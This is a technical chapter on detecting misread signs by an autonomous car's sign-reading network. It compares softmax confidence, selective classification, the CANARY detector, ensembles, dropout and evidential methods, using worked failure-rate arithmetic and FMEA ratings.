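A team can also count a monitor twice by lowering the severity rating. As Quality Training Portal explains, the system's response can reduce a failure's effect. If the map comparison makes the car ignore the sign and alert the driver, the effect might fall from S = 10 to S = 6, the loss of a secondary function. But a team that enters S = 6 with M = 4 contradicts itself, because S = 6 is right only if the alert always comes, while M = 4 means that it comes in most conditions. Under the handbook's rule, as Ansys describes it in notes on its FMEA software, the priority uses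 the reduced severity only when M = 1. With any other M rating, some failures still have their full effect on the road, so S has to stay at 10.

One test can support several ratings if each rating draws on a different fact. The corrected handbook allows validation results to lower O, so a measured error rate can inform O while the maturity of the test method determines D. Tests of the map comparison provide evidence for M. They can also lower D in a separate row for the failure mode "comparison accepts a wrong limit", because the comparison is the item under test in that row. When several tests address the same failure, Omnex instructs teams to record only the best D, so several weak tests cannot combine into a strong rating.

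## Confidence scores and abstention

The simplest monitor for the sign reader flags every reading whose confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no second network or extra sensor, and more elaborate detectors have to outperform it to justify their added complexity. How many errors it catches depends on how wrong readings rank against right ones by confidence. Even on images that resemble the training data, some wrong readings rank near the top.

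### The maximum-softmax score

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how well the largest softmax probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Their image tests used three standard datasets.

| Images | Wrong answers | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
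| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Misread digits received an average confidence of 0.86. The score still works as a detector because correctly read digits usually scored higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore call the probability misleading in isolation but useful for comparing answers. In these three tests, the score was worse at detecting errors, as measured by AUROC, when the error rate was higher.

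A confidence score can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. On the digits, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.48, so averaged over thresholds, only about half of the flagged digits were misclassified.

### When to abstain

A selective classifier is a model that may withhold its answer. Its acceptance rate is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The invented detector from the first section answers 9,390 of 10,000 readings, and 80 of those answers are wrong. Its acceptance rate is therefore 93.9%, and its selective risk is 80 ÷ 9,390, or 0.85%.

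The same detector has a missed-failure rate of 40%. The two figures are linked:

missed-failure rate = selective risk × acceptance rate ÷ error rate without the detector

Here that is 0.0085 × 0.939 ÷ 0.02 = 0.40. Selective risk looks much better because it includes the network's own accuracy. A sign reader that is right 98% of the time has a selective risk of 2% even if its detector never flags anything. A team that uses a selective risk to justify its monitoring rating (M) credits the monitor with catching errors the network never made.

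The classic rule for setting the threshold bears the name of C. K. Chow, who worked on machine reading of printed characters in the 1950s. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it costs on average (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

If the loss from a misread sign is 50 times the loss from an abstention, the threshold is 0.98, and the rule rejects the network's reading of the 30 sign as an 80, which had a confidence of 0.947. The rule minimises the average loss only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches the true probability of being right. Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 are right only 95% of the time. The average loss from these answers is then 2.5 times the loss from an abstention, but the rule accepts them all because their stated confidence is above the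 threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the harms involved are often hard to quantify, as with disengaging an autopilot. The same difficulty applies to the sign reader. If the car discards a doubtful reading and keeps its old limit of 80 in a new 30 zone, abstaining does as much harm as misreading the sign. Abstention does little harm only when a safe response follows, such as handing speed control back to an attentive driver.

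### The risk-acceptance curve

Lowering the threshold from accepting almost nothing to accepting everything traces a curve of selective risk against acceptance rate. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plotted this curve for a CIFAR-100 network in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. The network was wrong on 29% of all images but on only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence. As a failure detector, the threshold that accepts only this half misses about 10% of the errors and raises a false alarm on about 34% of the correct answers.

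A small example shows how researchers reduce the curve to a single number. Ten sign readings are sorted by confidence, and the second and tenth are wrong. Each row of the table adds one more accepted reading.

| Accepted | Confidence of the added reading | Added reading | Selective risk | Silent failures ÷ all 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.10 |
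| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | right | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | right | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.92 | right | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.90 | right | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.85 | right | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.75 | right | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the mean of the selective-risk column, 0.203. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking does not reach zero, because accepting all ten readings means accepting both errors. A perfect ranking puts the errors in ninth and tenth place, which gives an AURC of 0.031. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.172 here.

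*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that excess AURC is still highly sensitive to the classifier's error rate, although it should measure only the quality of the ranking. A detector that assigns random scores is equally useless at any error rate, but its excess AURC is about 0.18 if the network errs on 20% of inputs and about 0.02 if it errs on 2%.

AURC also gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors. The wrong reading in second place is included in nine of the ten rows and makes up half of the accepted readings in the first of those. As a result, the AURC of 0.203 is slightly worse than the 0.200 expected from random scores, even though the AUROC of 0.56 is slightly better than chance. If the two errors moved to fifth and sixth place, the AUROC would fall to 0.50 but the AURC would improve to 0.149.

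*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in real data. On CIFAR-10, the method with the better AURC had both lower accuracy and poorer ranking. This happened because the other method made a handful of its 446 errors with high confidence, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their replacement, AUGRC, is the area under the curve in the last column of the table, which divides silent failures by all readings and not just by those accepted. It can be calculated directly:

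AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

For the ten readings, this gives 0.4375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.09, which is the rate of silent failures averaged over all thresholds. With the errors in fifth and sixth place, the rate rises to 0.10, so that ranking is worse by AUGRC as well as by AUROC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

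These areas help researchers compare methods, but the monitor in a car runs at one threshold. AUGRC also improves when the network becomes more accurate, and that improvement belongs under occurrence in the worksheet. To rate the monitor, the team needs the missed-failure and false-alarm rates at the threshold it will use.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose the threshold from data instead of costs. The team states a target for the selective risk, such as 1%, and a small probability δ of ending up with a threshold that breaks its stated bound. It also needs a set of labelled images that played no part in training the network. The procedure has four steps:

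1. Run the network on the images and sort them by confidence.
2. Place the threshold at the middle image and count the errors among the images it accepts.
3. Compute an upper bound b for the selective risk at that threshold.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Return to step 2 and halve the remaining range each time.

With m images, the search takes about log₂ m rounds. The bound in step 3 is the error rate b that solves

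probability of at most e errors in n accepted images, if the true rate is b = δ ÷ number of rounds

where e is the number of errors the team counted. If there were none, this becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ ÷ rounds, the equation behind the rule of three with a stricter right-hand side. Dividing by the number of rounds is the price of trying several thresholds on the same images, since each attempt is another chance to be misled by luck. With δ = 0.001 and 14 rounds, the team needs about 9,500 accepted images without an error to show a selective risk below 0.1%.

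Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001 throughout and checked each threshold on fresh images. The error among accepted images stayed within the bound every time, but the acceptance rate varied greatly.

| Network and images | Target | Accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
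| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |

The guarantee limits selective risk but does not directly limit how many errors the detector misses. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6.5% of images when it never abstains. At the 1% target, the detector misses roughly 11% of those errors and flags 17% of the correct answers. At the 5% target, the guarantee still holds, but the detector misses roughly 72% of the errors.

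The proof assumes that the labelled images and the images in use are independent draws from the same distribution. Thirty frames of one sign are not independent, and images from a snowy winter come from a different distribution than images collected in summer. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted inputs, so the rate on dirty signs can be much higher.

### Training a network to predict failures

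Softmax was not designed to detect errors, so a natural idea is to train something for that purpose. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out that the maximum-softmax score is the largest probability even when that probability belongs to the wrong class. The probability of the true class would be a better score. For the 30 sign misread as an 80, the largest probability is 0.947, but the true class, "30", received only 0.047. The answer must be right if the true class has a probability above ½, and wrong if that probability is below 1 divided by the number of classes.

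Nobody knows the true class when a classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability the classifier gives to that class. ConfidNet passes the classifier's internal features through five layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The classifier stays fixed, so its answers do not change. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet beat softmax confidence in every setting they tried, with the largest gains on small networks and simple datasets.

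A different approach builds abstention into the classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an extra class for "abstain" and treat the network's probabilities as bets in a horse race. A bet on the true class pays o times the stake, while money on "abstain" comes back unchanged:

loss = −log(o × probability of the true class + probability of abstaining)

If the payoff o is 1.5 and a dirty sign is equally likely to be a 30 or an 80, splitting the stake between the two returns 0.75, a loss of 0.29, whereas abstaining returns 1, a loss of 0. For a clear sign, staking everything on the right class returns 1.5, a loss of −0.41, so answering is better. The payoff must lie between 1 and the number of classes, because the best policy is always to abstain if it is lower and never to abstain if it is higher. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation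 and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule for using the trained network: accept an answer if o times its probability exceeds the probability of abstaining. Liu and colleagues instead adjust a threshold on validation images, which lets the team choose the acceptance rate without retraining.

Traub and colleagues later compared both methods with softmax confidence on FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. The table gives AUGRC scores, multiplied by 1,000, for test images that resemble the training data. Lower scores are better.

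| Images | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (CAMELYON-17) | 8.13 | 4.36 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.70 | 4.40 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.44 | 3.43 | 4.09 |
| Everyday objects (BREEDS) | 6.86 | 6.89 | 9.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 64.3 |

The gains on tissue slides are large, but on CIFAR-100 both methods do worse than the score they were meant to replace. On wildlife camera photographs, ConfidNet scored 82.0, compared with 48.0 for softmax. Differences in accuracy may also explain part of any gap, since Deep Gamblers trains a different classifier.

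Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retina photographs. The scores included ConfidNet, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout (which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off) and TrustScore (which compares distances to training examples). To control for differences in training, they applied the scores to the same classifier wherever possible and trained all classifiers with the same dropout setting. Earlier papers had often compared a method that used dropout with a softmax baseline trained without it, so some of the reported gains may have come from the training.

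None of the scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not reliably improve the detection of the errors that remained. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on the kidney cell and pneumonia datasets. Tests of most of the methods on two other network architectures gave the same result.

Softmax itself had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance, but Bernhardt and colleagues describe the share of errors it missed at a 20% false-alarm rate as still very high for most datasets. By a rough conversion, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 misses about 46% of errors at that false-alarm rate if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

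### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, try to supplement softmax confidence rather than replace it. Their argument begins with the features in the network's second-to-last layer. ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, has 768 of them. At any point in this 768-dimensional space, confidence rises fastest in one direction, and a small step in any of the 767 dimensions at right angles to it leaves confidence practically unchanged.

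This proves less than it seems to, because the same is true of any smooth single-number score. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the geometry gives only a necessary condition, and that experiments must show whether the other directions contain information about errors. In their experiments, much of the apparent information was redundant. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, rather than with the whole training set, raised the AUROC of a feature-based score by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence.

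The CANARY detector looks at what remains after removing the main patterns in the network's features. It uses only training images that the network classified correctly. Principal component analysis finds the 512 directions in which these images' features vary most. Removing those directions from the 768 feature dimensions leaves a residual with 256 dimensions. For a new image, CANARY measures the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class. If the network reads a sign as an 80 but the residual is far from those of genuine 80 signs, the reading is suspect.

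Distances and probabilities have different scales, so CANARY converts both into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. The confidence percentile, c, is the share of those images with the same or lower confidence. The residual percentile, r, is the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

score = w × ln(c) + (1 − w) × ln(r)

with a weight w chosen on ordinary validation images. Suppose the misread 30 sign has c = 0.40, an unremarkable confidence, and r = 0.01, a very unusual residual. With w = 0.70 the score is −2.02, the same as if both percentiles were 0.13. With w = 0.95 it is −1.10, which corresponds to 0.33. At the higher weight, even a strong warning from the residual hardly moves the result.

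The weight that worked best on the validation data was high for networks whose confidence was already a good detector. Shin and Kim tested each of five networks under 77 changed conditions: 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong (ImageNet-A), and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). The last two AUROC columns are averages over the 77 conditions.

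| Network | w | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Softmax AUROC, changed conditions | CANARY AUROC, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.876 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.861 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 tests by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.0002. Excess AURC depends on accuracy, but this doesn't distort the comparisons because each one uses the same network with and without CANARY. However, the count of 385 exaggerates the breadth of the evidence, since 375 of the tests use corrupted versions of the same ImageNet photographs.

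The gains are small, particularly where softmax was already good. For ViT-B/16, the average AUROC rose by 0.0008. Under the bell-curve assumption, that would lower the missed-failure rate at 20% false alarms from 25.9% to 25.7%. For EfficientNet-B4, the weakest of the five, the rate would fall from about 30% to 28.5%. The largest improvement in any group of tests was on ImageNet-R, where EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16's AUROC was only 0.684 with softmax confidence and 0.687 with CANARY.

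CANARY adds less when the baseline is better on ordinary images, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To rule out architecture as the cause, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the final stage of training. The version with the lower baseline gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. A team can therefore use its existing validation images to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding, although the law is a trend observed in a small number of networks, not a derived result.

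Other detectors sometimes did better than CANARY. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes averaged 0.801 for one network, against 0.796 for CANARY. CANARY's advantage is its consistency. TrustScore was the best detector in some of the 385 tests but fell as much as 0.13 below softmax in others. A team that cannot predict the conditions its product will face has good reason to prefer CANARY's small, steady gain, especially since CANARY needs no retraining and adds only about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

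Neither part of the score flags the error when an image looks typical of the wrong class. If dirt closes the open side of the 3 on a 30 sign so that it closely resembles an 80, the network's confidence is high and the residual lies among those of real 80 signs. Shin and Kim call this a structural blind spot and suggest that detecting such errors will require signals from outside the features CANARY uses.

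## Uncertainty from ensembles, dropout and related methods

CANARY's blind spot comes from relying on the features of a single network. A second network, trained separately, might have learned different features and read the dirty 30 sign correctly. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement gives the car a warning that the first network's confidence did not.

Researchers usually use differences of this kind to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned and which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If mud covers the first digit of a sign, more training data won't make the sign readable. Many researchers hold that softmax can capture only aleatoric uncertainty, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) quotes a decade of papers that say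 so. If they are right, estimators of epistemic uncertainty should catch errors that softmax confidence misses.

### What each method computes

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. The networks start from different random weights and receive the training images in a different order, so they end up with different weights. Each network then processes the input image, and the system averages their softmax probabilities. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that the original experiments showed a significant improvement with five members and little further improvement beyond ten.

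Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and average the results. This needs only one set of weights, so training takes much less computation than for an ensemble, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Bernhardt and colleagues used ten passes per image and saw no notable gain from more.

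The Laplace approximation starts from a network that is already trained and considers how far its weights could move before the training loss rises noticeably. It places a bell curve around the trained weights, wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. For a single weight,

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(curvature of the loss)

A curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and a curvature of 100 gives 0.1. The loss is a sum over all training images, so more data usually means more curvature and less uncertainty. Engineers often apply the method only to the last layer. The system then computes an image's features once and passes them through many sampled versions of the last layer to get probabilities. This takes little compute, but if the features of a dirty 30 sign already look like those of an 80, most versions of the last layer will classify it as an 80.

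An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in one pass. For each class it outputs an amount of evidence, and adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. The prediction and a common measure of epistemic uncertainty are

probability of a class = (evidence for it + 1) ÷ (total evidence + number of classes)

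uncertainty = number of classes ÷ (total evidence + number of classes)

With two classes, "80" and "30", evidence of 18 for "80" and 0 for "30" gives "80" a probability of 0.95, and the prediction has an uncertainty of 0.10. With no evidence for either class, each has a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1.

Distance-aware methods also need only one pass. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how far an image's features are from the centre of each class. Spectral-normalized Gaussian processes (SNGP) and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) constrain the network's layers so that distances between features better reflect differences between images. SNGP then replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, while DDU estimates how dense the training features are around those of a new image.

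| Method | Additional training | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | Four more networks | 5 passes, 5 sets of weights in memory |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has dropout | Typically 10 to 20 passes |
| Laplace, last layer | A fit after training | About 1 pass |
| Evidential network | A new network with a different loss | 1 pass |
| DUQ, SNGP, DDU | A new network with constraints or a different output | About 1 pass |

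An ensemble is probably fast enough for the sign reader. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, five in a row take 100 milliseconds, and the car in the earlier example had 3.7 seconds before it reached a dangerous speed. Memory and power may be tighter limits than time on a car's processor. Methods that need less computation can have other drawbacks. Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that made DUQ competitive on breast ultrasound images, where it classified 56% correctly, compared with 74% for an ordinary network.

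### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

entropy = −sum over classes of (probability × log of probability)

With natural logarithms and two classes, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when both have half. For an ensemble, or for repeated passes with dropout, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

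total entropy = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty in each member's own prediction. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which is zero if all members give the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge.

Suppose that five networks read a 30 sign and divide their probability between "80" and "30".

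| Probability of "80" from each network | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

In the top row, every network assigns 95% probability to its answer, but two give a different answer from the other three, so most of the entropy is epistemic. In the middle row, all five rate the sign as ambiguous. In the bottom row, all five give the same wrong answer with an average confidence of 0.95, which passes the threshold of 0.90. The epistemic part of the entropy is almost zero and the total is low, so the ensemble detects this silent failure no better than a single network would.

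The averaged confidence of 0.59 in the top row would trigger the same threshold without mutual information. An alarm based on mutual information alone would miss the ambiguous sign in the middle row, even though the ensemble has an even chance of misreading it.

Ensemble members agree on a wrong answer often enough to matter. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with about fifty human labels per image. One of its uncertainty scores measures disagreement about the class, and is zero whenever all members choose the same one. The paper rated how well each score ordered the images by risk of error, where 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one. The disagreement score was rated 0.62 with a deep ensemble, less than half of the way from random to perfect, and 0.98 with a last-layer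 Laplace approximation, which is nearly useless.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The split is useful only if its two parts measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods, 18 of them on ImageNet. They started each method from the same pretrained network, tuned its settings and repeated the training with five random seeds. In all twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranked the images in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

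Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less on ImageNet and concluded that the split fails in practice. Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation may be correct. They used the human labels in CIFAR-10H to calculate how much of each image's risk was irreducible and how much a better model could have avoided. These two true quantities had a correlation of 0.87.

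The objection weakens the case against the split more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where the estimate of 0.45 leaves a large gap to explain. It also gives little reason to use the split. On two datasets where the true quantities clearly differed, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone.

Detecting errors doesn't require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A misread sign is equally dangerous whether the cause is mud or a gap in the training data, and Paplhám and colleagues show mathematically that the best score for deciding when to abstain is the total expected loss, with both parts weighted equally. When they ranked the CIFAR-10H images by total uncertainty, all 14 methods did at least as well as with the epistemic part alone. For the deep ensemble, the distance from a perfect order was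 0.495 with the epistemic part alone and 0.461 with the total. The aleatoric part alone scored 0.462, so adding the epistemic part made almost no difference.

### An ensemble or one larger network

Disagreement has a precise meaning when the measure of quality is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and

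average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions

Three networks read "80" and two read "30". The five members' average score is 1.085 and the ensemble's is 0.696, so the variance is the difference, 0.389. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves on a typical member. It does not show that the ensemble's answer is right, and here the ensemble still wrongly reads "80".

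Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a single larger network gives the same improvement as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four small networks (ResNet-18) with one wider network on CIFAR-10, and both had a Brier score of about 0.084. The two approaches also helped on largely the same photographs. Their per-image improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81, and of 0.76 on a newer set of similar photographs.

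In another test, ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the uncertainty of the individual networks also rose. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, members disagreed to about the same degree on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

The study did not measure missed failures, and two models with the same Brier score can differ in how they rank their errors. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy. For failure analysis, however, their results undermine the argument that five networks provide a kind of warning that a single network cannot.

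### Evidential networks

An evidential network promises the benefits of an ensemble for the price of one pass, but its uncertainty may not mean what its name suggests. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that with several common training losses it does not. The training pushes the evidence towards a fixed target:

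evidence for a class → (true probability of the class) ÷ λ

where λ is a setting that the engineers choose. With λ = 0.01 and an unmistakable 80 sign, the target is 100 for "80" and 0 for "30", and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ 102, or about 0.02. The target is the same for a thousand training images and for a million. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on growing amounts of data, accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

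*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also concludes that it is not. An uncertainty estimate without a sound interpretation can still rank errors well, but the evidence that these methods do so is mixed. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that two evidential methods separated right from wrong answers considerably better than softmax confidence, but their networks were less accurate. The advantage disappeared when the comparison required similar accuracy.

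Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, explain the lower accuracy of evidential networks. Evidence cannot be negative, so these networks use functions that can assign an image zero evidence for every class when it matches them poorly. The network learns nothing from such images during training. They propose an additional training term to correct this.

A network that is better at detecting its errors can still have more silent failures if it is less accurate. In the tests by Paplhám and colleagues, an evidential network ranked images by expected loss better than any other method, but it classified only 90.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.9% for the deep ensemble. At those rates, the evidential network would make 970 errors on 10,000 images and the ensemble would make 410. If the evidential network's detector missed 20% of its errors and the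 ensemble's missed 40%, the evidential network would have 194 silent failures and the ensemble 164.

Shen and colleagues suggest a remedy that requires more computation during training. Engineers train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. In use, this network needs only one pass per input, and it detected errors better than most standard evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100.

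### Gains over softmax confidence

No score consistently beat softmax confidence in the medical tests by Bernhardt and colleagues, which also included the Laplace approximation and DUQ. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the wider literature. In the larger comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the softmax baseline, and newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout.

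An AUROC gain of 0.014 only slightly reduces missed failures. The ResNet-50 in the CANARY experiments had an AUROC of 0.876 on ordinary images. Under the bell-curve assumption, that means missing about 21% of errors at a 20% false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.890 would reduce this to about 19%.

Even that difference may not change what a system does. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared seven scores for deciding whether a robot acts or defers to a person, using a model that was right 63.5% of the time on first-person video. Four scores came from softmax, two from dropout and one from an ensemble of three. With thresholds set so that the robot acted equally often under each score, all seven produced nearly the same decisions. The much bigger problem was that all seven were weak at detecting errors. Softmax entropy, for example, had an AUROC of 0.666, so by the same bell-curve estimate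 it would miss about 59% of errors at a 20% false-alarm rate.

The best case for ensembles comes from *probly*, a software package and benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026). On ImageNet, they ranked answers by total uncertainty and measured accuracy as the system rejected more of them. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it did so more because of how they built their ensembles than because of how they expressed uncertainty. Two evidential methods did consistently worse than the single network.

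On CIFAR-10, the AURC in the same benchmark was 0.30% for a deep ensemble, 0.68% for a Laplace approximation and 1.04% for dropout. The ensemble did better partly because it made fewer errors. Using networks from this benchmark, Paplhám and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.1% for the ensemble and 5.2% for Laplace. If both ranked their errors equally well, that difference would lower the AURC from 0.68% to only about 0.5%, so the ensemble probably ranked its errors better too. However, Paplhám and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 0.461 against 0.495, on a scale that adjusts for each model's overall loss. They measured loss against the human labels rather than simply counting errors.

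Among these methods, a deep ensemble is the most likely to detect more errors than softmax confidence. It has a noticeable advantage on small photographs but no consistent advantage on medical images. Mucsányi and colleagues advise against choosing a method based on CIFAR-10 results, because in nine of their 13 tasks the methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

The benefit to accuracy is more dependable. In the tests by Bernhardt and colleagues, combining three networks reduced the error rate on abdominal CT images from 9.8% to 7.9%, about a fifth. A similar reduction in the sign reader would lower its errors from 200 to 160 in 10,000. If the detector still missed 40% of errors, silent failures would fall from 80 to 64. This reduction improves the frequency or occurrence rating, not the monitoring rating (M).

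Averaging can even raise the missed-failure rate, because it corrects errors on which the members disagree, and low confidence would have flagged many of those. If the detector already caught 35 of the 40 corrected errors, the missed-failure rate would rise from 40% (80 of 200 errors) to 47% (75 of 160), even though the car had become safer.

### Segmentation and object detection

These comparisons mostly concern networks that give one answer per image. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their study, since few other datasets have the repeated human labels needed to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

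A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel, and the entropy split applies to each pixel separately. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) averaged the two kinds of uncertainty over all pixels of its test images. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on images from a different dataset, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Both kinds behaved as they should, but these averages do not show how many misclassified pixels a threshold on uncertainty would catch.

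Averaging entropy over an image can also hide a dangerous error. A distant pedestrian may occupy 200 pixels out of 2 million. If the entropy of those pixels rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the average for the whole image rises by only 0.00005. A useful monitor has to measure entropy by region, and the team has to decide how large a region of wrong pixels counts as a failure.

In an ensemble of object detectors, the software must first match the boxes that different members draw around the same object. If three of five detectors draw a box around a pedestrian and two do not, the disagreement reveals a possible miss that a single detector could not signal. If all five miss the pedestrian, there is again no box to score. YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of the people in the photographs that Zimmermann and colleagues used. Five detectors with that miss rate would all miss the same person 0.6% of the time if their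 misses were independent, but close to 35.7% of the time if they all missed the same small or half-hidden people.

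## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An ensemble gives a warning only when its members disagree. If none of the five networks has a class for the 20 sign, all of them may read it as a 30. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this case by comparing the input with the training data and flagging an image that looks unlike that data, however confident the network is.

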